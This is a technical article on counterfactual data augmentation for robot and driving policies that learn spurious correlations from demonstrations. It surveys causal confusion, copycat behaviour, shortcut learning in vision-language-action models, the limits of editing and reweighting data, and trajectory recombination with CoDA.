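# Counterfactual data augmentation for policies trained on spurious correlations

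## Why do learned policies rely on the wrong features?

Counterfactual data augmentation adds altered copies of recorded examples to the training data of systems that learn to act from recorded behaviour. Each copy changes chosen factors, such as the position of an object, the lighting or the wording of an instruction. Researchers use it because these systems often learn to depend on a feature that happened to accompany the right action in the recordings, and then fail when that feature no longer accompanies the right action.

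A policy is a learned rule that maps what an agent observes to an action. For a robot arm, the observation might be a camera image and the action a small movement of the gripper. A recording of the arm at work is a trajectory, a sequence of steps called transitions. Each transition holds a state, the action taken there, the state that followed and sometimes a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the action the expert took in each recorded state. Offline reinforcement learning looks for the policy that would collect the most reward, so it can make use of a mediocre demonstrator's recordings. Both methods learn from a fixed dataset, without trying out actions during training.

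Suppose a person repeatedly steers a robot arm through two kitchen chores, always opening a sliding cabinet before a microwave. The cabinet is therefore open whenever the arm reaches for the microwave. A policy trained on these recordings can get the microwave frames right by responding either to the request and the position of the microwave handle or to the open cabinet. If it responds to the open cabinet, it may send the arm to the cabinet or leave it hovering when asked to open the microwave while the cabinet is closed. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella et al., 2024) describes the reverse case, in which the microwave is opened first in the demonstrations and the policy may then be unable to slide the cabinet open while the microwave is shut.

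The open cabinet is a spurious feature, an input that predicts the right action in the training data but not in every situation where the policy is used. It predicts the action because of a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate without either causing the other. Here the confounder is the demonstrator's fixed routine, which left the cabinet open and then moved the arm to the microwave. Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on correlates of the right action instead of its causes. The kitchen recordings also never include a request for the microwave with the cabinet closed. That case lies outside the data's support, the set of combinations that occur in it, so training did not determine what the policy should do there.

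### The previous-action experiments

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the term "causal confusion" and illustrates it with two driving policies. One learns from images that include the dashboard, and the other from the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The first policy can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly but is useless on the road, because the light is an effect of braking.

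The car example is an illustration, and the experiments used five standard control tasks: MountainCar (a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Each task had one added nuisance variable, the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, it was an extra number in the state, at a position the learner did not know. In the Atari games, it was a small symbol on the screen. The comparison policies had the same architectures and trained on the same demonstrations, but with random noise in place of the extra number or without the symbol on the screen.

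Every policy reached near-zero error on held-out expert steps, but their rewards differed when they acted. Policies trained without the nuisance variable approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same level or never reached it. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action played worse than the one that didn't, even though it predicted held-out expert moves more accurately.

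The experimenters planted this nuisance themselves, which leaves open whether it also arises without intervention. De Haan and colleagues point to driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks of the same architecture on overhead images from the video game GTA V. Only one of the networks also received the car's own past positions as input.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
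|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with the history input predicted the demonstrations better but drove only a little over half as far as the one without it. The results for interventions and collisions have wide spreads. No experiment altered the history input during driving to test how the network used it, so causal confusion is an inference here, though it fits the pattern in the controlled tasks.

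### Why low training loss does not reveal the fault

Training loss compares the policy's output with the expert's action in states that the expert visited. A policy that uses the microwave handle and a policy that uses the cabinet output the same actions in all of those states, so their losses are equal. If the spurious feature is easier to read, the policy that uses it may even have a lower loss, as in Pong. Validation on held-out recordings does not distinguish the two policies either, because those recordings come from the same kitchen and follow the same routine.

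Statistics computed from the recordings cannot reliably separate causes from correlates. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how many bits of information each input carried about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the nuisance input they had added carried 0.654. A standard causal discovery method would then measure how much information each input adds once the preceding state and action are known. By that measure, all three values fell below 0.03 bits, and the nuisance had the highest. The present state in MountainCar follows from the previous state and action, so the true causes add no information, and the method would wrongly indicate that none of the inputs influences the expert. De Haan and colleagues therefore used targeted interventions, in which candidate policies act in the environment or an expert answers queries.

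Unlike an ordinary classifier, a cloned policy affects the inputs it later receives. Its small errors lead to states that the expert never visited, where it makes further errors, even if it uses the right features. Its actions also change how its inputs are correlated, so a correlation that held while the expert was in control may vanish when the policy takes over.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, isolated the most common form of this problem. For example, when a car waits at a red light and drives off on green, the expert's actions are a long run of "brake" followed by a long run of "throttle". A rule that repeats the previous action is wrong only when the light changes. During training, the previous action always comes from the expert, so the rule is correct again after that one miss. On the road, the previous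 action is the policy's own, so a policy that has learned this rule keeps braking because it was already braking, and never sets off.

A policy can learn to copy the expert's previous action even when that action is not an explicit input. Two consecutive camera frames are usually enough to recover it, and designers have good reason to supply them because a single frame does not show how fast other cars are moving. Wen and colleagues expect this copycat behaviour wherever the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions can be recovered from the observation history.

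The idea was tested on six simulated robots, with velocities hidden and the policy given the two latest observations. Copying was measured by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. On Hopper, the squared prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.00107 for the cloned policy, so the clone's actions were much easier to predict from its past ones. The clone was also more predictable than the expert on the other five robots. One walking robot fell over because its policy kept sending the same command to the right knee, and some cloned policies for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, never got the robot moving.

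In a second comparison on Hopper, the policy with the lower held-out prediction error earned less reward. The plain clone predicted the expert's next action with an error of 0.00089 and earned a reward of 293. Another policy, trained to discard surplus information about the previous action, had an error more than ten times as large, 0.00948, but earned 683. The expert earned 1,780.

These results also show that more information does not always make imitation worse. In five of the six tasks, the clone with two observations did better than the clone with one, and for HalfCheetah the reward rose from −38 to 820. Past frames contain both the velocities the policy needs and the previous action that misleads it, so removing them is not a general fix.

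### Saying what would have happened

"The cabinet does not matter" is a claim about what would happen if somebody changed the cabinet. Recordings in which nobody changed it cannot express that claim, and a structural causal model can. In the account of Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, such a model is a set of equations, one for each variable, giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. For the moments at which the arm approaches the microwave, the kitchen needs three:

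- cabinet state = a function of the stage of the demonstrator's routine
- action = a function of the stage of the routine, the position of the microwave handle and the tremor of the demonstrator's hand
- next microwave state = a function of the present microwave state, the action and the friction in the door hinge

The tremor and the friction are shocks, meaning outside values that the recorded state and action do not determine. The cabinet does not appear on the right-hand side of any equation, which means that it has no causal effect on the other variables in the model. This is an assumption about kitchens and demonstrators, and Kaddour and colleagues warn that such assumptions often cannot be tested with the available data.

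An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. For example, suppose somebody pushes the cabinet shut just before the arm sets off for the microwave. In the model, this replaces the first equation with the constant "closed" and leaves the other two unchanged, so the demonstrator still reaches for the microwave. Selecting the recorded frames with a closed cabinet gives a different answer, because those frames come from early in the routine, when the arm was on its way to the cabinet. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with an espresso machine, whose gauge reading predicts the pressure in the boiler, although forcing the needle to zero doesn't change that pressure. Similarly, forcing the brake light on and watching whether the driver brakes would expose the dashboard policy's mistake.

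A counterfactual is what would have happened in one recorded case if one thing had been different and the remaining shocks had stayed the same. Suppose the hinge was stiff in one demonstration and the door opened only halfway. To work out how far it would have opened with the cabinet closed, we first infer the shock from the recording, here an unusually stiff hinge. Then we set the cabinet to "closed", and finally we run the equations forward with the inferred stiffness. The door again opens halfway. An intervention skips the first step and draws the stiffness from its usual range, which gives a spread of outcomes for kitchens in general.

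The cabinet is irrelevant to opening the microwave, and an ideal policy would ignore it. Correlations between two relevant features need different treatment, because the policy needs both features and has to learn how they combine. Suppose the recordings always show a red kettle on the back burner and a blue one on the front, and each request names a colour. The colour decides which kettle the arm should fetch, and the location decides where the arm must go. A policy can learn that "red" means "back" and, when asked for the red kettle, grasp the blue one if someone has swapped them. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar test, in which colours and directions of motion were correlated during training and recombined for the evaluation. The policies did not guess at random between the objects. Their accuracy differed sharply between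 the recombined layouts, as one would expect if they were relying on the training correlation.

Some edits to the data make the recorded movement wrong. The movement toward the microwave is still correct after digitally closing the cabinet, but swapping the kettles makes the movement toward the back burner wrong for "red", and training on a copy that keeps it would teach the policy that error.

### The same fault in large robot policies

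Early demonstrations of the problem used small networks, but it also appears in larger models trained on far more data. Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take images and a written instruction and output actions. Many are trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recorded episodes from separately collected datasets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on that pool to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the constituent datasets. All three consistently went to pick up a coke can, a task that occurs only in a different constituent dataset.

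Their explanation starts with the make-up of the data. To measure diversity within a constituent dataset, they turned the first image of each episode into a feature vector, computed exp(−t·d²) for pairs of vectors at distance d, averaged over the pairs and took the inverse. The constant t sets how close two images must be to count as similar, and a dataset full of near-duplicates scores low. The same calculation on pairs drawn from two different datasets measures disparity, and the ratio of disparity to diversity indicates how fragmented the pooled data is. The robot datasets were much less diverse than common image collections. Even DROID, which was collected with variety in mind, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. The tasks also hardly overlapped, with only 165 of 182,158 occurring in more than one dataset and only 3.70% of dataset pairs sharing any task.

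A short calculation links islands to spurious features. Let u be a relevant factor, such as the task, and v an irrelevant one, such as the camera angle. Suppose two datasets of equal weight share no values of either, and that u and v are independent inside each. Across the pool, the camera angle then reveals which dataset a frame belongs to, and this is worth exactly one bit of information about the task. Scaled by the average of the two factors' entropies (their variety, in bits), the shared information is

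4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of both factors inside both datasets. With one task and one camera angle per dataset, C is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the angle gives the task away completely. With four equally frequent tasks and four equally frequent angles in each dataset, C is 8 and the ratio falls to one third.

Xing and colleagues also derive an upper bound that shrinks as the datasets overlap, but it is too strong because it reaches zero whenever they share all their values. For example, two laboratories might both use cameras 1 and 2 and tasks 1 and 2, with each laboratory choosing camera and task independently. If the first picks camera 1 nine times in ten and task 1 nine times in ten, and the second does the same with camera 2 and task 2, the scaled shared information in the pooled data is about 0.32 even though the overlap is complete. To remove the correlation, the frequencies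 have to match as well as the values.

The experiments broadly support this. In LIBERO, a simulated test suite for a robot arm, Xing and colleagues trained policies on data that paired one range of camera angles with one set of object positions and another range with another set, then tested them on the swapped pairings. They used a vision-only policy, a small vision-language-action model and π0, a large one already pretrained on robot data. More variety within each half of the data, or less distance between the halves, reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three, except that more object positions did not help the vision-only policy, which received no instruction specifying the goal. But when the number of camera angles rose from two to ten and each task had its own angle, the small model's success on the swapped pairings fell to zero.

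On a real arm, they fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of two instructions, each filmed from a different camera position, and swapped the positions for the test. Human raters scored videos of the trials 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for none. The average shortcut score was 0.6, and the arm succeeded in 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, reduced the shortcut score to 0 and raised success to 75%. Generating synthetic views of the existing recordings from the other camera's position instead gave a score of 0.15 and 55% success. These figures are coarse because each condition had only ten trials. The third-object demonstrations also enlarged the training set, and there was no control policy trained on as many extra demonstrations of the original kind. It is also still unclear which correlations the policies trained on the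 full pool exploit.

For instructions there is a tidy argument that training loss hardly penalises the fault. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives it, and *APT* (2026) repeats it. If each scene in the data nearly always comes with the same instruction, the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, H(instruction | image), is at most some small number ε. The instruction cannot tell the policy more about the action than was uncertain about the instruction itself, so

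H(action | image) − H(action | image, instruction) ≤ H(instruction | image) ≤ ε.

The two terms on the left are the lowest losses that a policy can reach without and with the instruction. If there are two instructions and the image reveals the right one 99 times in 100, ε is about 0.08 bits. The best policy that ignores language therefore has a loss at most that much higher than the best policy that uses it. The bound does not prove that training produces the policy that ignores language. Both papers argue that it does because that policy is simpler to learn.

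*LangForce* (2026) describes policies that follow visual correlations instead of the instruction when the scene nearly determines the goal. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the models' brittleness under visual change to spurious correlations. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) traces the effect inside the networks by blocking selected connections. In the early layers, visual features that correlate with the task pull the action representation toward the shortcut, and later layers pull it back toward the instruction in only some models.

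Language can also mislead a policy. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies that use the instruction to select a familiar trajectory or location from the demonstrations, and use the image only to adjust the arm's movement. Making such a policy more sensitive to the instruction may not help it reach an object that has moved.

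## Why should counterfactual data remove a spurious correlation?

Counterfactual data augmentation is meant to make a spurious feature useless for predicting the recorded actions. Suppose the training data contain two versions of every reach for the microwave, one with the cabinet open and one with it closed, and the arm moves identically in both. A policy that responds to the state of the cabinet then predicts the arm's movement no better than one that ignores it.

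The argument has four premises:

1. The designer can identify the spurious feature.
2. The designer can alter it without altering the right action.
3. The altered examples look like what the policy would observe if the feature really had its new value.
4. The policy then gains nothing by using the feature.

### Finding the feature

Recordings alone are not enough to identify the spurious feature. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *ZIN* for data pooled from several environments without a record of where each example came from. In their counterexample, a label and two features, A and B, each take the value 0 or 1. In the pooled data, A matches the label in 75% of cases and B in 85%. Two processes could produce this data. In the first, A causes the label and the label causes B, which matches it in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, B causes the label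 and the label causes A, which matches it in 80% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other. The spurious feature is B in the first process and A in the second, but both processes produce the same pooled frequencies.

Lin and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. In one dataset the digit's shape determined the label, and in another its colour did. EIIL, which infers the environments itself, scored 67.2% on test images when shape was the cause and 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, which is given the environment labels, scored 66.4% and 84.7% respectively. The missing knowledge therefore has to come from outside the input-label pairs, such as from environment labels, interventions like those of de Haan and colleagues, or a designer's understanding of kitchens.

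Augmentation can help less if it randomises a useful feature. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied models that recognise animals in photographs from fixed wildlife cameras. The exact arrangement of trees in the background is specific to each camera, but the background also shows the habitat, which helps to tell species apart. Pasting each animal onto backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species gave a macro F1 score (which weights rare and common species equally) of 36.5 on unseen cameras, compared with 34.7 for pasting it onto any background and 30.2 for leaving the images unchanged. In their linear model, randomising every camera-dependent feature leaves an excess error that does not shrink however many cameras supply data.

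A designer can also miss a spurious feature. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, pasted photographs of birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark to some, so that both the scene and the watermark usually matched the type of bird. Swapping the scenes at random during training raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 66.5% to 93.4%. But accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, because the model no longer relied on the scene, which had previously outweighed the watermark. Randomising both features raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. *ExMap* (2024) reports that retraining a model against one of two spurious features in car images increased its reliance on the other.

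### Altering the feature and nothing else

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, state when an edit is equivalent to an intervention. They treat an image as f(h_d, h_y), where h_d stands for the features that depend on the circumstances of the recording and h_y for those that depend on the label. The edit must satisfy

edit(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y),

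where do(h_d) means setting those features by intervention. In words, editing the finished picture must give the same result as changing the circumstances and then taking the picture. Closing the cabinet digitally meets the condition if a photograph of the kitchen with the cabinet really closed would look the same and the features that determine the reach stay as they were. Ilse and colleagues concede that designers usually cannot check whether an edit reaches all the features it should and spares the ones it shouldn't.

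An edit that also changes what determines the right action produces a wrong training label. Alavi derives the share of such bad edits at which training fails in a simplified linear model. Suppose the true cause matches the label in 95% of cases, and one spurious feature that the edits leave alone matches it in 90%. The share of bad edits must then stay below (0.95 − 0.90)/(2 × 0.95 − 1), or about 5.6%, for the model to remain correct whenever the cause matches the label but the spurious features don't. If the edits randomise every spurious feature, the limit rises to 50%. In the bird experiment, when only the scenes were randomised, 5% bad edits cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi's paper is a single-author preprint that discloses the use of AI tools in drafting its proofs, but its simulations agree closely with the formulas. Its experiments with deep networks agree less well,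 and in one of them accuracy declined gradually where the linear theory predicts a sharp threshold.

Unrealistic edits cause a different problem. If digital editing leaves a faint seam around the cabinet door, a policy can follow the cabinet in frames without a seam and ignore it in frames with one. This policy fits all the training data but still follows the cabinet in the real kitchen, where there are no seams. An editing program may also fail to make the change. When Alavi replaced exact edits with ones from an image generator on Waterbirds, a standard set of bird images, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.5% to 80.0%. Across the datasets he checked, only 14–43% of the accepted edits had switched the background.

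### What the policy still gains

The last premise is a matter of arithmetic, and a small example shows how much the result depends on the proportions of real and altered data. The expert's action a is +1 or −1 with equal probability, such as steering right or left. The policy sees x, which is a plus noise of variance 1, and z, which equals a in 90% of recorded cases. It predicts the action as w_x·x + w_z·z, where the weights minimise the average squared error.

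Let c be the average of z times a, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the recordings. The average of x² is 2, the average of z² is 1, and the best weights satisfy

2·w_x + c·w_z = 1
c·w_x + w_z = c.

The solution is w_x = (1 − c²)/(2 − c²) and w_z = c/(2 − c²). Redrawing z at random in every example makes c zero. An equal mix of real and redrawn examples makes c 0.4. The table gives the weights and the squared errors when z still equals a in 90% of test cases and when it does in only 10%.

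| Training data | Weight on x | Weight on z | Error, training correlation | Error, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 1.65 |
| Equal mix | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Fully redrawn | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A policy that always outputs zero has an error of 1, so under the reversed correlation the policy trained on real data does worse than one that ignores its inputs. If the car uses only the sign of the prediction, the policy trained on real data steers the right way in 91% of cases under the training correlation and 20% under the reversed one. The policy trained on fully redrawn data steers the right way in 84% of cases under both.

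Training on the fully redrawn data nearly doubles the error as long as the recorded conditions last, because x is noisy and z contains information about the action that x lacks. The policy trained on real data has the lower error as long as z equals a in more than about 76% of the cases it encounters, so the choice depends on how far the designer expects the correlation to weaken. If x had no noise, least squares would put no weight on z even with the real data, and the redrawn data would not increase the error in this example. This does not hold for every training method. Alavi cites earlier work showing that gradient descent can make a classifier rely on spurious features even when the true cause predicts the label perfectly.

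The equal mix leaves 37% of the original weight on z. Redrawing 90% of the examples leaves a weight of 0.04, and only redrawing all of them removes the weight entirely. A designer who wants to keep the real examples can instead add a copy of each one with the opposite value of z. The two halves then have correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, which cancel. The kitchen data at the start of this section were balanced this way. Experiments are needed to determine how the mixing ratio affects trained policies.

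The example also shows what would happen if the policy could tell which examples had been redrawn. A flexible policy could then use the weights from the first row on real examples and those from the last row on redrawn ones. Its average training error would be 0.38, compared with 0.46 for the single set of weights fitted to the mix, so training would favour it. In use it would see only unedited inputs, and its error under the reversed correlation would be 1.65, the same as without augmentation.

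### Edits that cover only some of the useful features

The edits so far change an irrelevant feature and keep the label. Researchers in natural language processing often do the opposite, asking people to make the smallest change to a text that reverses its label, then training on both versions. The irrelevant parts of the text then appear with both labels, so they no longer help predict the label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows that this removes the spurious correlation in a linear model if the edits change every robust feature. A feature is robust if its relation to the label stays the same in new conditions.

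If the edits change only some robust features, the unchanged ones also appear with both labels. Nothing in the training data then distinguishes them from spurious features, so the model learns to ignore them. In driving, this would happen if an edit turned a red light green and changed the label from "brake" to "drive on" but left a stationary queue visible ahead. The queue would appear equally often with both actions, so the policy would learn to ignore it. The new label would also be wrong, because the car should still wait.

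Joshi and He also ask when partial editing is worse than none. In their model, each feature's mean flips sign with the label, all noise variances are 1, and the robust and spurious features carry equally strong signals. Let m be the edited features' share of the squared robust signal. By their Proposition 1, the augmented model has the larger test error when m is below (1 + √13)/6, about 0.767. Working through the stated assumptions gives a lower threshold of 1/2. The ideal model's weights are half the robust means, the unaugmented model's are a third of all the means, and the partially augmented model's are 1/(1 + m) times the edited means. On test data where the spurious features are pure noise, the mean squared difference from the ideal predictions is 1/6 without augmentation and (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)) with it, and these are equal at m = 1/2. With either threshold, editing less than half of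 the squared robust signal is worse than leaving the data unedited.

They found similar failures in RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and the edited sets consisted of 700 originals and 700 edited versions. A model trained on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary examples. But it did worse than the ordinary model on other kinds of edit, scoring 67.8% against 75.2% on edits that replaced words and 55.0% against 69.3% on edits that changed a negation. Training on one broad category, edits that replaced whole phrases, carried over better to other kinds. Including more kinds of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on a separate dataset.

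The editors also often produced contradictions by adding a negation, which introduced a correlation between the two. On test sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

### Edits that guess the hidden circumstances

To generate a counterfactual, a person or program must first infer the shocks of the recorded case, and several sets of shocks often fit the recording. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) analyse what happens when the generator considers only the most likely set.

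In their example, a classifier judges whether a product review is helpful, which depends on its content and not on whether the reviewer likes the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward, using a positive tone for products they like and a negative tone for those they don't. The tenth is sarcastic, using a positive tone for products he dislikes and a neutral tone for those he likes. A positive review therefore has a 0.9 probability of coming from someone who likes the product. A generator based only on this more likely explanation makes just a negative copy of the review. If it also accounted for the sarcastic reviewer, it would make a neutral copy too. Without that copy, and if the training data contain no neutral reviews, a classifier can treat positive and negative reviews alike but still treat neutral ones differently.

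Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing the most likely context never imposes a stronger invariance than considering all of them, and in general imposes a weaker one. They propose sampling contexts in proportion to their probability given the example, or covering all the likely ones. The argument uses constructed cases, so it does not measure how much accuracy a real generator would lose. The same ambiguity arises in the kitchen, where a microwave door may have opened only halfway because its hinge is stiff or because the gripper slipped. If every copy assumes a stiff hinge, the data will not include what would have happened after a slip.

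### How many examples augmentation needs

Reweighting the recordings can also break a correlation, without inventing any data. *Causal-structure Driven Augmentations for Text OOD Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) compares reweighting with counterfactual augmentation on hospital notes, where a caregiver's writing style is correlated with the patient's condition because hospitals send certain patients to certain staff. The goal is a classifier that is optimal when caregiver and condition are independent. The paper's first lemma states that such a classifier has the lowest worst-case error over all changes in how caregivers are assigned to conditions, and that its error is the same under every such change.

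Reweighting moves the data toward that goal by giving each example with condition y and caregiver c the weight P(y)P(c)/P(y, c), so that rare combinations count for more. In the steering example, cases in which z disagrees with a get a weight of 5 and the others get 0.56. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 100 recordings weighted this way are equivalent to about 36 equally weighted ones. If z agreed with a in 99% of cases, 100 recordings would be equivalent to about four. If a combination never occurs, like the microwave request with the cabinet closed, there are no examples of it to reweight.

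Augmentation instead generates the note that each caregiver would have written about each patient. With N training examples, the following bound on the classifier's error in the uncorrelated condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error ≤ error on the augmented data + √(log(1/δ)/N) + D + λ.

D is the average distance between the generated notes and the true counterfactual notes, and λ is the extra error from optimising for the generated notes instead of the true ones. The corresponding bound for reweighting has no D or λ, but its sampling terms grow with the dependence between caregiver and condition. Augmentation therefore needs fewer examples if the counterfactuals are accurate. If they are inaccurate, D does not shrink as N grows, whereas the penalty for reweighting does, as long as every combination of caregiver and condition occurs. Comparing upper bounds does not prove which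 method is better in a given case. In simulations with deliberately corrupted counterfactuals, augmentation kept its advantage until the corruption was strong.

Generating a caregiver's version of a note also requires causal assumptions. If a caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure, a generator that doesn't adjust for this may reproduce high readings as part of her style and add false ones to other patients' notes. Feder and colleagues match similar patients using medication and laboratory records, and assume that these records capture every common cause of the caregiver assignment and the text. In a test on restaurant reviews where mentions of food were artificially correlated with the rating, ordinary training reached 64% accuracy, reweighting 68% and matched augmentation 75%. Adding reviews that a language model wrote without matching lowered accuracy to 62%, so the extra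 text alone did not produce the gain.

### From single predictions to sequences

In behaviour cloning, the argument applies to each recorded step, provided that the edited observation is realistic and the recorded action is still right for it. As in text, partial edits and guessed circumstances can do damage, and reweighting cannot supply a combination that is missing from the robot recordings.

The sample-size bounds apply less well to demonstrations, because they assume independently drawn examples. Consecutive frames of a demonstration are nearly identical, so ten demonstrations of 500 frames contain far less information than 5,000 separate situations.

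The worst-case guarantee also assumes that only the correlation between the attribute and the label changes, but in control, a policy's actions change which states it visits. The accuracy given up for robustness can also have a larger effect over a sequence of decisions. If a task needed 20 correct steering decisions in a row with independent errors, then under the training correlation the policy trained on real data would complete it in about 15% of attempts, compared with about 3% for the policy trained on fully redrawn data. Real tasks often allow recovery from a mistake, so these figures exaggerate the loss.

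Edits to a sequence also have to be consistent across frames. If a program chooses the cabinet's state separately for each frame, the door flickers between open and closed, which a policy that sees several frames will never encounter in a real kitchen. Choosing the state once per trajectory avoids this. The copycat problem is harder to fix by editing, because changing the positions in past frames to hide the previous action also changes the apparent velocity, on which the right action may depend.

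Offline reinforcement learning needs a correct reward and next state as well as a correct action, because many of its methods learn from the reward and the estimated value of the next state. If an edit closes the cabinet in the current state but leaves it open in the next one, the data contain a cabinet that opens by itself. Closing it in both states is correct if the arm is reaching for the microwave and touches nothing else. But if the arm is pulling the cabinet's handle, the cabinet's next position depends on the action, so the same edit produces an impossible transition.

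## How can parts of recorded trajectories be recombined?

A program can recombine recordings by copying an object's present and next states together from one recording into another. Suppose one recording shows the arm reaching for the microwave beside an open cabinet, and another shows a closed cabinet that nothing touches. Copying both states of the closed cabinet into the first recording produces an example nobody demonstrated, in which the arm reaches for the microwave beside a closed cabinet. If the program copied only the present state, the cabinet would seem to open by itself. Each part moves as it did in a real recording, so nobody has to model hinges or friction. But the combination is possible only if the arm and the cabinet would not have affected each other.

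### Two arms too far apart to touch

Two parts of a system are locally independent in a particular state if neither influences the other in that state, even if they can interact in others. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) illustrates this with a two-armed robot. One arm can push the other when they are close together, but when they are too far apart to touch, the left arm's next position depends only on its own position, command and shocks.

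A causal model that has to hold in every state cannot make use of this. It needs an arrow from the left arm to the right arm if the left arm can affect the right one in even a single state, so in the model of the two-armed robot everything influences everything. Pitis and colleagues therefore define a local causal model, which keeps the same equations but restricts them to a region of states and actions. Arrows that make no difference within the region disappear. For the left arm, the general equation is

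next left = f(left, left command, right, right command, left shock),

and in the region where the arms are far apart it shrinks to

next left = f(left, left command, left shock).

### The swap, step by step

Their method, CoDA, needs a state description that lists the parts separately, such as the position and speed of each object. It takes two recorded transitions and combines them in five steps:

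1. Compute a mask for each transition. The mask is a table of ones and zeros showing which parts of the present state and action influence which parts of the next state.
2. Find the connected components, which are sets of parts linked to each other by ones in the mask but not to anything else.
3. Pick at random a component, or a group of components, that is separate from the rest in both transitions.
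4. Copy the first transition and overwrite the chosen group's present state, action and next state with those from the second.
5. Compute a mask for the result, and keep it only if the chosen group is still separate.

When the two arms are far apart, the mask looks like this:

| Influence from | On the left arm's next state | On the right arm's next state |
|---|---|---|
| Left arm | 1 | 0 |
| Right arm | 0 | 1 |
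| Left command | 1 | 0 |
| Right command | 0 | 1 |

Each arm is a component with its own command, so the right arm in one recording can be swapped for the right arm in another. If the left hand is holding a block, the block is part of the left arm's component and has to move with it.

The last step is needed because two safe transitions can produce an unsafe combination. Suppose that in one recording the left arm works at the centre of the table while the right arm is folded away, and in another the positions are reversed. The arms are far apart in both recordings. After the swap, both arms are at the centre, and their recorded next states may show them passing through each other. An accurate mask for the proposed transition links the two arms, so CoDA discards the transition.

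Swapping can produce many combinations. If n transitions come from a region with m independent parts, each part can come from any of the n transitions, which gives n^m combinations. A hundred transitions of the two-armed robot give 10,000. Pitis and colleagues also consider a simulated world of four bouncing shapes. If 80% of 2,000 recorded transitions involve no collision and each of those has four separate components, there are 1,600⁴ combinations, or about 6.5 trillion. These are upper limits, since the final check rejects some proposals. The combinations also contain no new movement of any single part, so if the cabinet were open in every recorded frame, no swap could close it.

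Recombination weakens correlations between parts. Suppose half of the recordings show a robot arm reaching for a microwave beside an open cabinet, and the other half show it moving a kettle beside a closed one. If the program draws each copy's cabinet at random from all the recordings, the cabinet is closed in half of the copied microwave reaches. In an equal mix of recorded and copied reaches, it is closed in a quarter, so it still helps to predict the task, but less than before.

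CoDA cannot create new examples of contact between the parts it swaps, so contact makes up a smaller share of the enlarged dataset. A successor, MoCoDA, uses a learned dynamics model to handle parts that share influences.

### Ice in one of two rooms

Two parts can be independent within each of two regions but dependent across both. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of which is icy. Within either room the floor is always the same, so it explains none of the differences in how a robot moves there, and the mask shows no influence from floor to movement. But a program that swaps the floors may combine ice with a movement recorded on a dry floor, such as an abrupt stop where the robot should have slid.

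Their Proposition 1 states the missing condition. Two groups of parts are independent across the combined region if and only if they are independent in each region and each group follows the same equations in both. The robot's movement fails this condition because the same command has different effects on ice and on a dry floor.

The final mask check does not catch the error because the swapped transition lies in the icy room, where the mask again shows no influence from floor to movement. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that a zero in the mask is not enough to identify where a swap is valid, but they assume that this causes no trouble for their learned masks. A designer who pools recordings therefore also has to consider whether the same physical rules applied in all of them.

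### Which shocks stay the same

In the earlier example of the microwave door that opened only halfway, a program could replace the open cabinet beside it with a closed one from another recording. The arm and the door keep their recorded movements, and therefore the same shocks. The door still opens halfway, and nobody has to work out whether the hinge was stiff or the gripper slipped. For the arm and the door, the swapped transition is a counterfactual in the full sense. It also avoids guessing at hidden circumstances, which Mouli and colleagues found could bias generated examples.

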